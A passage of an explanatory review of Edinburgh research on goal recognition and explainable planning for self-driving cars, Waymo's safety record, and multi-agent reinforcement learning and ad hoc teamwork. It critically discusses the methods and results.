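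For each feature that might be missing, OGRIT adds a second feature that records whether the relevant area is hidden. For example, a tree can test the speed of an oncoming vehicle only after checking that the car can see the lane where that vehicle would be. Ordinary training would often miss the benefit of combining the two tests, because knowing that a lane is visible may not be informative by itself. The researchers therefore made the training algorithm look one step ahead and evaluate both tests together.

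The researchers calculated which areas would be hidden from each car in recordings from 11 junctions and roundabouts. At the four locations from the GRIT study, OGRIT gave the true goal a higher probability than GRIT did, and came close to the results of a version with no hidden areas. The LSTM again did best overall. OGRIT took 26 milliseconds on average, which is about five times as long as GRIT but still fast enough to use while driving.

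This study also tested IGP2's inverse planning on real traffic, where it did worse than OGRIT at three of the four places. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues suggest that IGP2's fixed set of manoeuvres may not match how people drive. Inverse planning also ignores a useful clue, the car's position when it first came into view. Both routes that IGP2 compares start from that position, so if a car is already in the turning lane, IGP2 doesn't count this as evidence that it will turn.

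OGRIT's ability to work in new places is less certain. The researchers trained it on one set of roundabouts and tested it on a roundabout from another set. They used only the angle between the car's heading and the goal, because this feature transferred best, so the test left out most of the features that make the trees informative. OGRIT beat IGP2 but did worse than the LSTM, especially in the later part of each journey.

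Z3 proved two of the three properties the team tried. One was that at a junction with two possible goals, OGRIT is never more certain of a car's goal when oncoming traffic is hidden than when it is visible. For the property that failed, the researchers expected a car stopped at a junction to be more likely to turn right if oncoming traffic was hidden than if the road was visibly clear. Z3 found an exception in which another stopped car was 8.5 metres ahead, which would explain the stop equally well. Like IGP2, OGRIT has a fixed list of goal types, and the team suggests reporting a goal as "unknown" when all the likelihoods are low.

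### Driverless cars in 2026

The Edinburgh researchers tested their methods in simulation and on recorded traffic. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Motional, have since used tree search to drive a car on public roads. Their planner, *TreeIRL*, combines Monte Carlo tree search with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. They report that it outperformed other planners in simulation and in more than 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas, and believe it was the first planner based on this kind of search to drive on public roads. Their result suggests that developers can combine search and learning. But 500 miles is far too little to measure safety, since human drivers are involved in only a few injury crashes per million miles.

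Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more evidence. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

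The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo did the analysis itself, and raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American research body, studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

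Waymo did especially well at intersections, where predicting other drivers' goals matters a great deal. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, of which there were 88 compared with an expected 169. Albrecht and colleagues developed IGP2 partly to make self-driving cars less hesitant, and cited a magazine article about why people keep rear-ending these cars. Waymo's figures don't show which vehicle was behind or whether hesitant driving contributed.

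The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

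The safety record and the freeway ban don't settle whether self-driving cars need interpretable planning. The crash figures reflect the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so they can't show how much the planning contributes. They do weaken one argument for formal proofs. Brewitt, Gyevnar and Albrecht had argued that it would take billions of miles of driving to show that a car is safe, but a few hundred million were enough to show a large reduction in injuries. However, that evidence applies only to the kinds of road in the comparison, and a company that moves onto freeways has to collect new evidence there while carrying passengers.

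IGP2 might have made the same mistake with the patrol car. The goals it considers for other drivers are places to reach or stop at, and a police driver holding back traffic has a different purpose. In the lane-change test, IGP2 moved out to avoid being delayed by a slowing car, which is the wrong response to a patrol car. Because the planner is interpretable, engineers could afterwards look at the goal probabilities, see that the right goal was missing and add it. With decision trees like GRIT's, they could also try to prove that the system would recognise the new goal in any surrounding traffic, provided its sensors had identified the patrol car.

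## Explaining a self-driving car's decisions to people

A passenger who wants to know why the car is changing lanes needs an answer in ordinary words, not the goal probabilities that an engineer can look up in the planner. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes CEMA, a method that produces such answers for cars driven by the IGP2 planner. All five authors, including Stefano Albrecht, Shay Cohen and Christopher Lucas, were at Edinburgh. They presented CEMA at the AAMAS conference in 2024.

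CEMA gives both *teleological* explanations, which describe the purpose of an action, such as arriving sooner, and *mechanistic* explanations, which describe what led to the action, such as another car slowing down.

### Rewinding the scene

CEMA follows a theory of human judgement that Lucas developed with Tadeg Quillien. According to the theory, people explain an event by imagining similar ways things could have gone, then picking the factor that most reliably occurs with the event across those cases. CEMA follows the same steps, using a simulator to generate the alternatives.

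A person first has to translate the passenger's question into a fixed format that identifies the action and when it happened. CEMA then rewinds the scene to a moment before the action and simulates 100 alternative futures. In each one, it picks the other cars' goals and routes at random, as IGP2's own search does, and IGP2 plans the self-driving car's actions. CEMA records whether the car performed the action, along with each part of the car's reward, such as journey time, acceleration and whether there was a collision.

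IGP2 considers some futures so unlikely that 100 simulations might never include them. CEMA therefore evens out the probabilities a little:

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

Here θᵢ is IGP2's probability for one possibility, d is the number of possibilities and α is 0.1. If IGP2 assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 to three routes, CEMA uses 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08 instead.

To find the purpose of the action, CEMA compares the average rewards r in simulations with and without it:

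effect = mean(r | action) − mean(r | no action)

The part of the reward with the largest difference, in either direction, becomes the explanation.

To find the mechanism, CEMA describes the other cars by yes-or-no features, such as whether a car brakes, stops, turns right or is slower than the self-driving car. It does this separately for the period before the action and the period from the action's start onwards. It then fits a logistic regression, which weights each feature by how well it predicts whether the self-driving car performed the action. For mechanisms, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the self-driving car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the decision can also turn out differently.

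Finally, a program called SimpleNLG uses fixed grammar rules to put the highest-ranked causes into a sentence. Gyevnar and colleagues preferred it to a neural language model partly because such models hallucinate.

### Why the car changed lanes

In the lane-change situation from the IGP2 tests, another car cuts in from the left and slows for an exit. The self-driving car's display shows that the car is about to move left, and the passenger asks why.

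Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car changes lanes in 60 of the 100 simulations, and that it reaches its goal in an average of 8 seconds in those 60 and 11 seconds in the other 40. If acceleration and collisions hardly differ between the two groups, the purpose of the lane change is to save time. Suppose also that the other car brakes in 50 of the 60 simulations with a lane change but in only 10 of the 40 without one. The odds of a lane change are then 5 to 1 when the other car brakes and 1 to 3 when it does not. These odds differ by a factor of 15, so a logistic regression on this feature alone would give it a weight of log 15, or about 2.7. A feature that was equally common in both groups, such as a third car waiting at the junction, would get a weight of zero.

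CEMA's actual answer was that changing lanes would reduce the time to the goal. When asked why, it answered that the other car would be slower, and then that the other car would decelerate and turn right. When finally asked what would have happened if the other car had not cut in, CEMA answered that the self-driving car would have gone straight on.

In this chain, the other car's slower speed relative to the self-driving car may be partly a result of the lane change, although CEMA presents it as a cause. CEMA compares the two cars' speeds during and after the lane change as well as before it, and the self-driving car can go faster once it no longer has to stay behind the slower car. The other car's braking doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how fast the self-driving car goes.

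### Tests of CEMA in simulation

Balint Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the four situations from the original IGP2 study, using five short conversations. The causes it selected agreed with the explanations that IGP2's developers had given for the car's behaviour. Two of those developers, Albrecht and Gyevnar, also worked on CEMA, so this is not an independent check.

CEMA also found the same main causes when the team added more traffic. The lane-change scenario with 20 cars had 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA still identified the right causes with only a few simulations, although the weights were less certain.

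To see how much the explanations depended on accurate predictions, the researchers raised α in steps from 0 to about 32. At the highest setting, the three routes in the earlier example would each have a probability of about a third, whatever IGP2 had predicted. The weights of the causes barely changed. This suggests that the explanations tolerate errors in the predicted probabilities, but the test didn't cover missing goals, because every simulation still used IGP2's own list of goals and routes. The stability also has a drawback, because people can't detect bad predictions from an explanation that stays the same when the predictions are nearly random.

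### Comparison with explanations written by people

The team then compared CEMA's explanations with human ones. They showed 54 people in the United States short animations of driving and asked them to explain what one car did. From the 382 usable explanations of the four CEMA scenarios, they picked 25 good ones for each scenario and added five from CEMA. A second group of 200 people rated random selections of these from 1 to 5. For half of this group, CEMA's explanations were in bold, with a note that the car had generated them.

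According to the team's statistical model, CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 with the label and 3.1 without it, while the human explanations scored about 3.1 in both cases. CEMA did about as well as carefully selected human explanations, which is a good result for sentences as short as "It will decrease the time to goal." The paper's main text reports the label's effect the other way round, which doesn't match how the team set up the model.

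The evidence that the explanations increased trust is weaker. Participants rated nine statements about self-driving cars, such as whether they felt safe relying on one. About half rated them before reading any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale in the second group. Everyone read a mixture of human and CEMA explanations, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA. The analysis also treated each person's nine answers as coming from nine different people, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

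People who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings also trusted self-driving cars more. The researchers suggest that CEMA's explanations may improve trust more than human explanations do, but people who already liked self-driving cars may have given higher ratings to explanations that sounded as if they came from one.

### How people explain what a car does

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, looks more closely at which explanations people prefer. The study used 14 animated scenarios, including one in which a child follows a ball into the road. The 54 people who wrote the explanations appear to be the same as in the CEMA study. Each watched seven scenarios and answered four questions about each, meant to produce different kinds of explanation. The questions asked what the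 car did (descriptive), why it did that instead of something else to reach its goal (teleological), how the situation influenced it (mechanistic), and what changes would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Half the writers read that the vehicle was a "self-driving car", and half that it was a "car".

Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations, but not the plain descriptions. Each explanation received at least five ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and the researchers averaged these into a single quality score. The raters also judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions.

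Explanations answering the teleological and mechanistic questions scored higher than counterfactual explanations, by about 0.1 in the researchers' model. This small difference remained after they controlled for length, and counterfactual explanations were the longest on average. How much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's purpose was the best predictor of a high score, whichever question the writer had been answering. It was also the best predictor of whether raters thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

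People mentioned purposes even when nobody asked for them. Phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to" appeared in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions. Nearly three-quarters of the other explanations mixed at least two types, so the preference for purpose does not mean that people want purposes alone.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred counterfactuals when a simple program made the decision, such as whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car in traffic as an agent with goals, so explaining its actions by their purpose seems more natural. The wording of the questions may also explain the difference, because in the counterfactual question writers were asked to change the scenario, not to explain it. "If there were no pedestrians, the car would have sped up" reasonably answers that question but only indirectly explains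 why the car stopped.

Explanations scored about equally well and seemed to mention purpose equally often whether the vehicle was called a "self-driving car" or a "car". The researchers conclude that people are as willing to attribute goals to a machine as to a human driver. This is convincing for the people who wrote the explanations, but the rating questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the study doesn't show whether readers judge a purpose differently when a person is driving.

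These results support CEMA's design, which uses counterfactual simulations to find causes but usually presents them as purposes and mechanisms. A statement of purpose is accurate for IGP2 because its reward includes journey time. But a neural network trained to copy human drivers may have no such term, so "it wanted to save time" could be a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the network made its decision.

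### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA builds its explanations from a fixed set of features, and someone has to translate each question by hand. In 2025 the group tried using a language model to translate the questions and write the explanations, in a method called AXIS (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). CEMA samples 100 futures at random, whereas AXIS has the language model choose which alternatives to simulate.

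The model starts with the question and a text record of each car's position, speed and actions. It can then make one of four requests: add a car, remove a car, make a car take a different action at a given time, or look up what a car was doing. The simulator carries out the request and returns the result as text, along with the self-driving car's rewards. The model writes a provisional explanation and makes another request, for up to ten rounds. On average it stopped after about five. It then writes a final explanation from everything so far.

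In the lane-change example, the model DeepSeek-R1 had the simulator prevent the other car from cutting in, and the self-driving car stayed in its lane. Removing the other car had the same effect. These experiments are more direct evidence than a correlation that the other car influenced the decision to change lanes.

The researchers tested five language models on ten driving situations, including two with an irrational driver and three with a hidden vehicle. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by the researchers. Claude also used the explanation to predict the self-driving car's goal and next action, choosing each from four options. Without any explanation, it predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions correctly.

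| Model that wrote the explanation | Correctness: alone | with AXIS | Goals predicted (%): alone | with AXIS | Actions predicted (%): alone | with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59 | 73 | 59 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50 | 73 | 59 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45 | 64 | 27 | 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55 | 68 | 59 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 50 |

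Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but action prediction got worse for three. Each percentage is based on 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 per cent is a gain of three questions. Without the simulator, the explanations were hardly any use for prediction, and some seem to have misled the judge.

The comparison also gives AXIS an unfair advantage. A model working alone had one attempt at each explanation, while the AXIS scores come from whichever round the judge rated highest. Choosing the best of several attempts would raise the average even if the simulations didn't help. A real passenger couldn't choose the best round this way, because the choice depends partly on already having the correct explanation.

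Gyevnár and colleagues also report averages over all the rounds, which are fairer. In the five situations with ordinary drivers, AXIS raised average correctness in 18 of 25 combinations of model and situation. In the two with an irrational driver, it did so in only 4 of 10, although three of the declines were from a perfect score on a single question. AXIS therefore probably helps with ordinary traffic, but there is little evidence that it helps when another driver behaves unexpectedly, which is when people may most want an explanation.

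The judge had its own biases, such as marking explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that most passengers would not want. The researchers plan to repeat the test with people.

### What explanations could do for safety

Reassuring passengers does not in itself make a car safer. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues at Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt and the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed 84 publications to find out what explanations could do besides reassure people. They sorted the explanation methods into five groups, most of which are more useful to engineers than to passengers.

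The most thorough approach is to build the system from parts that people can understand, as with IGP2 and GRIT, but this takes a lot of expert knowledge. If the system is a neural network, engineers can instead train a simpler model to imitate it and study that model. This can help them find what causes errors, such as the conditions in which a detector misses objects. But the explanations aren't guaranteed to be correct, because the two models may differ in the case that matters. The review classes CEMA as a method of this kind, although CEMA's simulations run the planner itself rather than an imitation.

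An understandable model can also act as a monitor while the car is driving. For example, a network might recognise a traffic sign, and a separate check might confirm that the sign has the right colour, shape and symbols. Other monitors use decision trees to estimate whether a planned action is dangerous. Monitoring is the most direct way for explanations to improve safety, because the car can reject a bad decision before acting on it. But a monitor may miss dangerous actions if it is too simple, and running it takes computing time that the car may not have.

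Many neural networks can produce a map of the parts of an image they weighted most heavily. These maps take little effort to produce, but Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that they can look plausible but be wrong, and that they rarely contain enough information to improve safety. The five publications in the smallest group use understandable methods to make simulated road users behave in ways that expose a car's weaknesses before it goes on the road.

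The review found that only three of the studies on understandable planning and prediction included users, and none of those on monitoring did. So many papers claim to make cars more trustworthy without checking whether people became better at judging when to trust them.

### When a good explanation supports a bad decision

An explanation can make people trust a decision they should have questioned. Some of CEMA's answers show how this could happen. In the junction situation, the self-driving car pulls out without giving way to a stopped car that has priority. When asked whether this could have caused a crash, CEMA answered that "a collision would not have occurred".

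That answer comes from simulations that use the same model of other drivers that IGP2 used to make the decision. If the model is wrong, the decision and the reassurance will both be wrong. One of the AXIS tests has almost the same situation, but the stopped driver changes their mind and goes straight on, and the two cars collide. Before the crash, nothing independent of that model would have made CEMA's answer less confident.

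A language model can also make the car's reasons for a manoeuvre sound better than they were. CEMA found that the purpose of the lane change was to save time. With AXIS, several models instead wrote that the car moved to avoid a "potential conflict" with the other vehicle, which suggests danger. But DeepSeek-V3's own simulation had shown only that the car would have had to slow down if it stayed in its lane. Removing the other car shows that it influenced the decision, but not whether the self-driving car was avoiding a crash or a delay. Passengers may accept a risky manoeuvre more readily if they believe it was made for safety.

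Gyevnar and colleagues warn that explaining an accident as if the car had human intentions can draw attention away from the company that built it. They also point out that people may find an explanation satisfying without getting better at predicting what the car will do.

The CEMA study can't show how serious the problem is, because the car made no mistakes in any of its scenarios, so a higher trust score was always a reasonable response. To test for misplaced trust, researchers would need to show people both good and bad decisions. Suppose that, without explanations, passengers accept 70 per cent of good decisions and 30 per cent of bad ones. If explanations raise these figures to 85 and 45 per cent, passengers trust the car more but are no better at telling good decisions from bad. If the figures become 85 and 15 per cent, the explanations have helped passengers tell them apart, even though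 overall trust may not have changed.

Accurate explanations can also reduce trust for good reasons. CEMA's explanation for why its car had not stopped to give way was that stopping would have taken longer. Several participants in that study said they would prefer a more cautious car, and trust remained low overall. A passenger who learns that a car pulled out to save a few seconds may reasonably object, and an engineer who hears enough of these objections can increase the planner's penalty for taking risks.

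## Learning to act with other agents, including unfamiliar ones

IGP2 plans around other drivers using goals and manoeuvres its developers listed in advance. Agents can instead learn from experience how to deal with others, but this is harder than learning alone because the other agents may change their behaviour during training, and afterwards an agent may meet others it never trained with. Stefano Albrecht's group at Edinburgh studied both problems, mostly in small simulated games.

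### Why learning is harder when others learn too

In *level-based foraging*, a game the group often uses, agents and food items occupy squares of a grid, and each has a level. At every step, an agent can move in one of four directions or try to load an item next to it. Loading works only if the levels of the agents loading the item at that moment add up to at least the item's level. In one version, agent i's reward is:

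rᵢ = (item's level × level of agent i) / (sum of all items' levels × sum of the loading agents' levels)

Suppose the items' levels add up to 6, and agents of levels 1 and 2 together load an item of level 3. The first agent gets 3 × 1 / (6 × 3), or 0.17, and the second gets 0.33.

Now suppose the weaker agent is standing next to that item. Early in training its partner moves at random, and even when the partner is in the right place it tries to load only one step in five, so loading seems almost worthless to the weaker agent. If the partner later learns to stay by the item and load it, the same action becomes valuable, and the weaker agent's earlier experience is misleading even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. The agents also face a combinatorial explosion. Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴, or 625, joint actions at every step, and few of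 them earn a reward.

### Sharing experience

In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), all then at Edinburgh, trained each agent on the other agents' experience as well as its own.

An *actor-critic* agent has two parts. The actor is its policy π. The critic estimates V(o), the total future reward to expect after observing o. When an action brings reward r and a new observation o′, the agent compares the result with what the critic expected:

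A = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

If A is positive, the action went better than expected, and training makes it more likely. With shared experience, the policy of agent i has the loss:

Lᵢ = −Aᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) − λ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ)

wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

The first term trains agent i on its own action in the ordinary way. The sum also trains it on the action of every other agent k, which agent i's own critic evaluates. The weight wₖ corrects for another policy having chosen the action. If agent k chose it with probability 0.4 and agent i would have chosen it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.5. The parameter λ controls how much the other agents' experience counts, and the researchers set it to 1.

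They compared this with agents that learned only from their own experience, a single network controlling every agent, and published methods such as QMIX. One test was a simulated warehouse in which robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward only when they deliver them. The table gives the share of food collected, the number of deliveries, or the reward for catching prey, depending on the test.

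| Task | Own experience | Single network | Shared experience | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 3 agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, both agents needed for every item | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Smaller warehouse, 4 robots | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Larger warehouse, 4 robots | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Three predators chasing one prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 |

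Sharing helped most where rewards were rare and made no clear difference on the easiest foraging task. Even with sharing, the agents learned to run away in a battle from the video game StarCraft.

Christianos and colleagues think that sharing experience works partly because it keeps the agents at a similar skill level. When robots learned separately, one that learned early could make all the deliveries, leaving the others little chance to earn a reward. A foraging agent that was more skilled than its partners tended to collect items it could lift alone. Agents that shared experience improved together, but they could still develop different habits, unlike copies of a single network.

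The extra computing was small, although the text of the paper gives the increase as under 3 per cent and the timings in it reach 3.9 per cent. A more important restriction is that the agents must have the same kinds of observations and actions, and what works for one must be useful to the rest. The comparison with QMIX is also imperfect because QMIX needs all agents to receive the same reward, so the researchers had to change some of the tasks for it.

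### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Research groups often choose different tasks and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares nine algorithms on the same 25 tasks, with all agents in a task receiving the same reward. The four Edinburgh researchers used 138,916 hours of processor time, or nearly 16 years, not counting the search for good settings.

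The algorithms belong to three families. In *independent learning*, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. In *central critic* methods, a critic uses information about the whole team during training, but each agent later acts only on what it can observe itself. *Value decomposition* learns a value for the team's joint action, built from one value per agent. The simplest version, VDN, adds these values, while QMIX combines them with a small network.

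The table shows six of the nine algorithms. A2C and PPO are two ways of training an actor-critic agent, and the researchers tested each with separate critics and with a central critic.

| Task | A2C: separate | A2C: central | PPO: separate | PPO: central | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 10×10 grid, 3 agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
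| Small warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Same warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A hard StarCraft battle | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| A game of tag | 17.4 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 31.2 |

The main finding is that the best approach depends on the task. Independent learning is often enough when agents can see everything, or when a simple strategy, such as heading for food near other agents, works well. A central critic helps most when agents see little and get in each other's way. In the warehouse, it made almost no difference with two robots, but it raised PPO's deliveries from 31.8 to 49.4 with four, which can block each other in the narrow aisles. Value decomposition worked well in StarCraft and tag but failed in the warehouse, where rewards are rare.

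VDN and QMIX may instead have done badly on large foraging grids because they had less training. Both reuse old experience, so the researchers gave them a tenth as many training steps as A2C and PPO. An independent learner that also reuses experience, and was trained for the same reduced number of steps, did badly on those grids too.

In the benchmark, agents also usually did better when they shared one network's weights. The network received each agent's identity as an input, so it could still learn a different role for each one. The result may therefore not contradict those of Christianos and colleagues, though it seems to.

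None of the nine algorithms solved one very small game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 1 | −25 | 0 | 10 |
| First agent: 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent: 3 | 10 | 0 | −25 |

If the other agent chooses at random, as it does early in training, actions 1 and 3 earn an average of −5 and action 2 earns 0.67. Both agents therefore learn action 2. Neither then gains by changing alone, because that would earn 0 instead of 2. Over 25 rounds the best possible total is 250, but all nine algorithms finished with about 50. When the researchers replaced the penalty of −25 with 0, all nine reached about 250. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes such comparisons on more complex cooperative tasks.

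### Working with strangers

The agents in these tests trained together. A rescue robot might have to work with people, or with another company's robots, without that preparation. In *ad hoc teamwork*, the designer controls one agent, which has to cooperate with teammates without having trained with them or agreed on a plan.

The approach of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, the full version of a 2013 paper, is to start with a set of guesses. Each guess, or *type*, is a complete program for how a teammate might behave. It takes the history of the game so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. As the game goes on, the agent updates the probability of each type θ by Bayes' rule:

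Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × π(a₁ | θ) × π(a₂ | θ) × …

Here H is the history, P(θ) is the prior probability of type θ, and π(a₁ | θ) is the probability that a teammate of that type would have taken the first observed action. Suppose there are two types with equal priors, and the agent observes two actions, each with probability 0.8 under the first type and 0.3 under the second. The likelihoods are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the probability of the first type rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88. A third action with the same probabilities would raise it to about 0.95. IGP2 later used similar reasoning to infer drivers' goals.

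The agent then plans a *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff given these probabilities. In an example with invented payoffs, teammates of the first type help with heavy items and those of the second type never do. Waiting by a heavy item is worth 0.5 with a helper and nothing without one, while fetching a light item is always worth 0.3. Before the agent observes anything, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.25, so it should fetch the light item. After it observes the two actions, the expected payoff of waiting rises to 0.44, so it should wait. In the full method, the agent plans several steps ahead, taking into account how the teammate will react and what its reactions will reveal.

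Multiplying probabilities causes trouble when people change their behaviour. If someone takes a single action that a type rules out, that type's probability falls to zero permanently. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore also tried adding the probabilities, with more weight on recent actions, so that a type's probability could rise again. But Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) showed in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that simple adding can give the wrong answer forever. If a teammate always plays A, and the two types are "always A" and "A or B with equal chance", multiplication eventually identifies the first type, but addition settles on a probability of two-thirds for it, however long the game lasts.

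Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method in a foraging game with two other players and eight items. The agent modelled the other players using four simple types, such as "go to the nearest food". None of the types was exactly right, because the players had limited sight or learned as they played, and some switched behaviour at random. In the games it completed, the agent still earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms, and more than three times as much when it gave recent actions more weight. It finished 83 per cent of games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the algorithms. Six people who played the same 1,000 games finished all of them.

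At a Royal Society science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors also played against an agent using the method and a rival program. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The agent and the visitor cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds in more than 28 per cent of matches, which never happened with the rival program. At rock-paper-scissors, the agent beat visitors 53.7 per cent of the time and the rival program beat them 44.0 per cent of the time. The programs' average payoffs did not differ significantly in either game, so the greater cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma mainly benefited the visitors.

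### When no type is right

The foraging test shows that inaccurate types can be good enough, and Albrecht and colleagues gave a simple example of this. An agent has to choose the same side as another player, who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's two types are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each predicts only about half of the player's choices, but the agent will succeed by the second round, because after seeing the player go left it drops the first type and correctly expects right.

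If the agent's only type is "right, left, right, left", however, it chooses the wrong side in every round and never finishes. Each failure is evidence against the type, but the agent has no other type to consider. IGP2 has the same weakness when a driver's goal is missing from IGP2's list.

Wrong predictions about other agents matter if they change the course of the game. Albrecht and colleagues compared a game played by an agent that relies on guessed types with the same game played by an agent that always knows the true types. They proved that if the two games move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, both agents have the same chance of finishing within any time limit. Designers can use this condition to define a good set of types, but an agent facing strangers can't check whether its own set meets the condition, because the comparison requires the true types.

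One practical remedy is to add a type that learns from the other player's actions. In the example, this type would learn to predict left, right, left, right and would gradually gain most of the probability. Another is to test statistically, during the game, whether a type could plausibly have produced the observed actions. Unlike Bayes' rule, such a test can reject every type on the list.

### Teams whose members come and go

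Writing types by hand becomes impractical in complicated games, and early methods assumed a fixed number of teammates. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*. Höpner was at Amsterdam, and the other three authors were at Edinburgh.

Their method, GPL, replaces written types with learned ones. One network summarises each teammate's behaviour so far as a list of numbers, and a second uses the lists to predict what each teammate will do next. A third estimates the value of a joint action to the learner by adding up contributions from individuals and pairs:

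Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

The learner chooses its own action by averaging these values over its teammates' predicted actions. Working with pairs keeps the calculation small, because five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions but only 25 individual values and 250 pair values. The same networks handle every agent and every pair, so they don't need to change when the team grows or shrinks.

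The researchers trained GPL in teams of up to three and tested it in teams of up to five. In Wolfpack, hunters must work together to surround prey. In FortAttack, defenders shoot attackers trying to reach a fort. The table gives average rewards.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL (Q-learning version) | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Graph network with predicted actions as input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
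| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| Agent trained jointly with others (MADDPG) | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |

GPL's lead over the plain graph network is within the margin of error in foraging but large in the other two games. The pair values explain much of the result in FortAttack. When a fellow defender hits an attacker, GPL learns that a defender shooting an attacker in range is valuable, and applies this to its own shooting. The other methods have to learn this from their own successful shots, which are rare early in training.

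The jointly trained agent did better with its training partners than with unfamiliar ones. Good teamwork among agents that learned together is therefore poor evidence of how any of them will behave in another team.

GPL's teammates came from the same set of fixed behaviours in training and testing, so the test covered new team sizes and mixtures but not new kinds of teammate. GPL also relied on a full view of the game. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends it to agents with a limited view.

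### Modelling a teammate from a limited view

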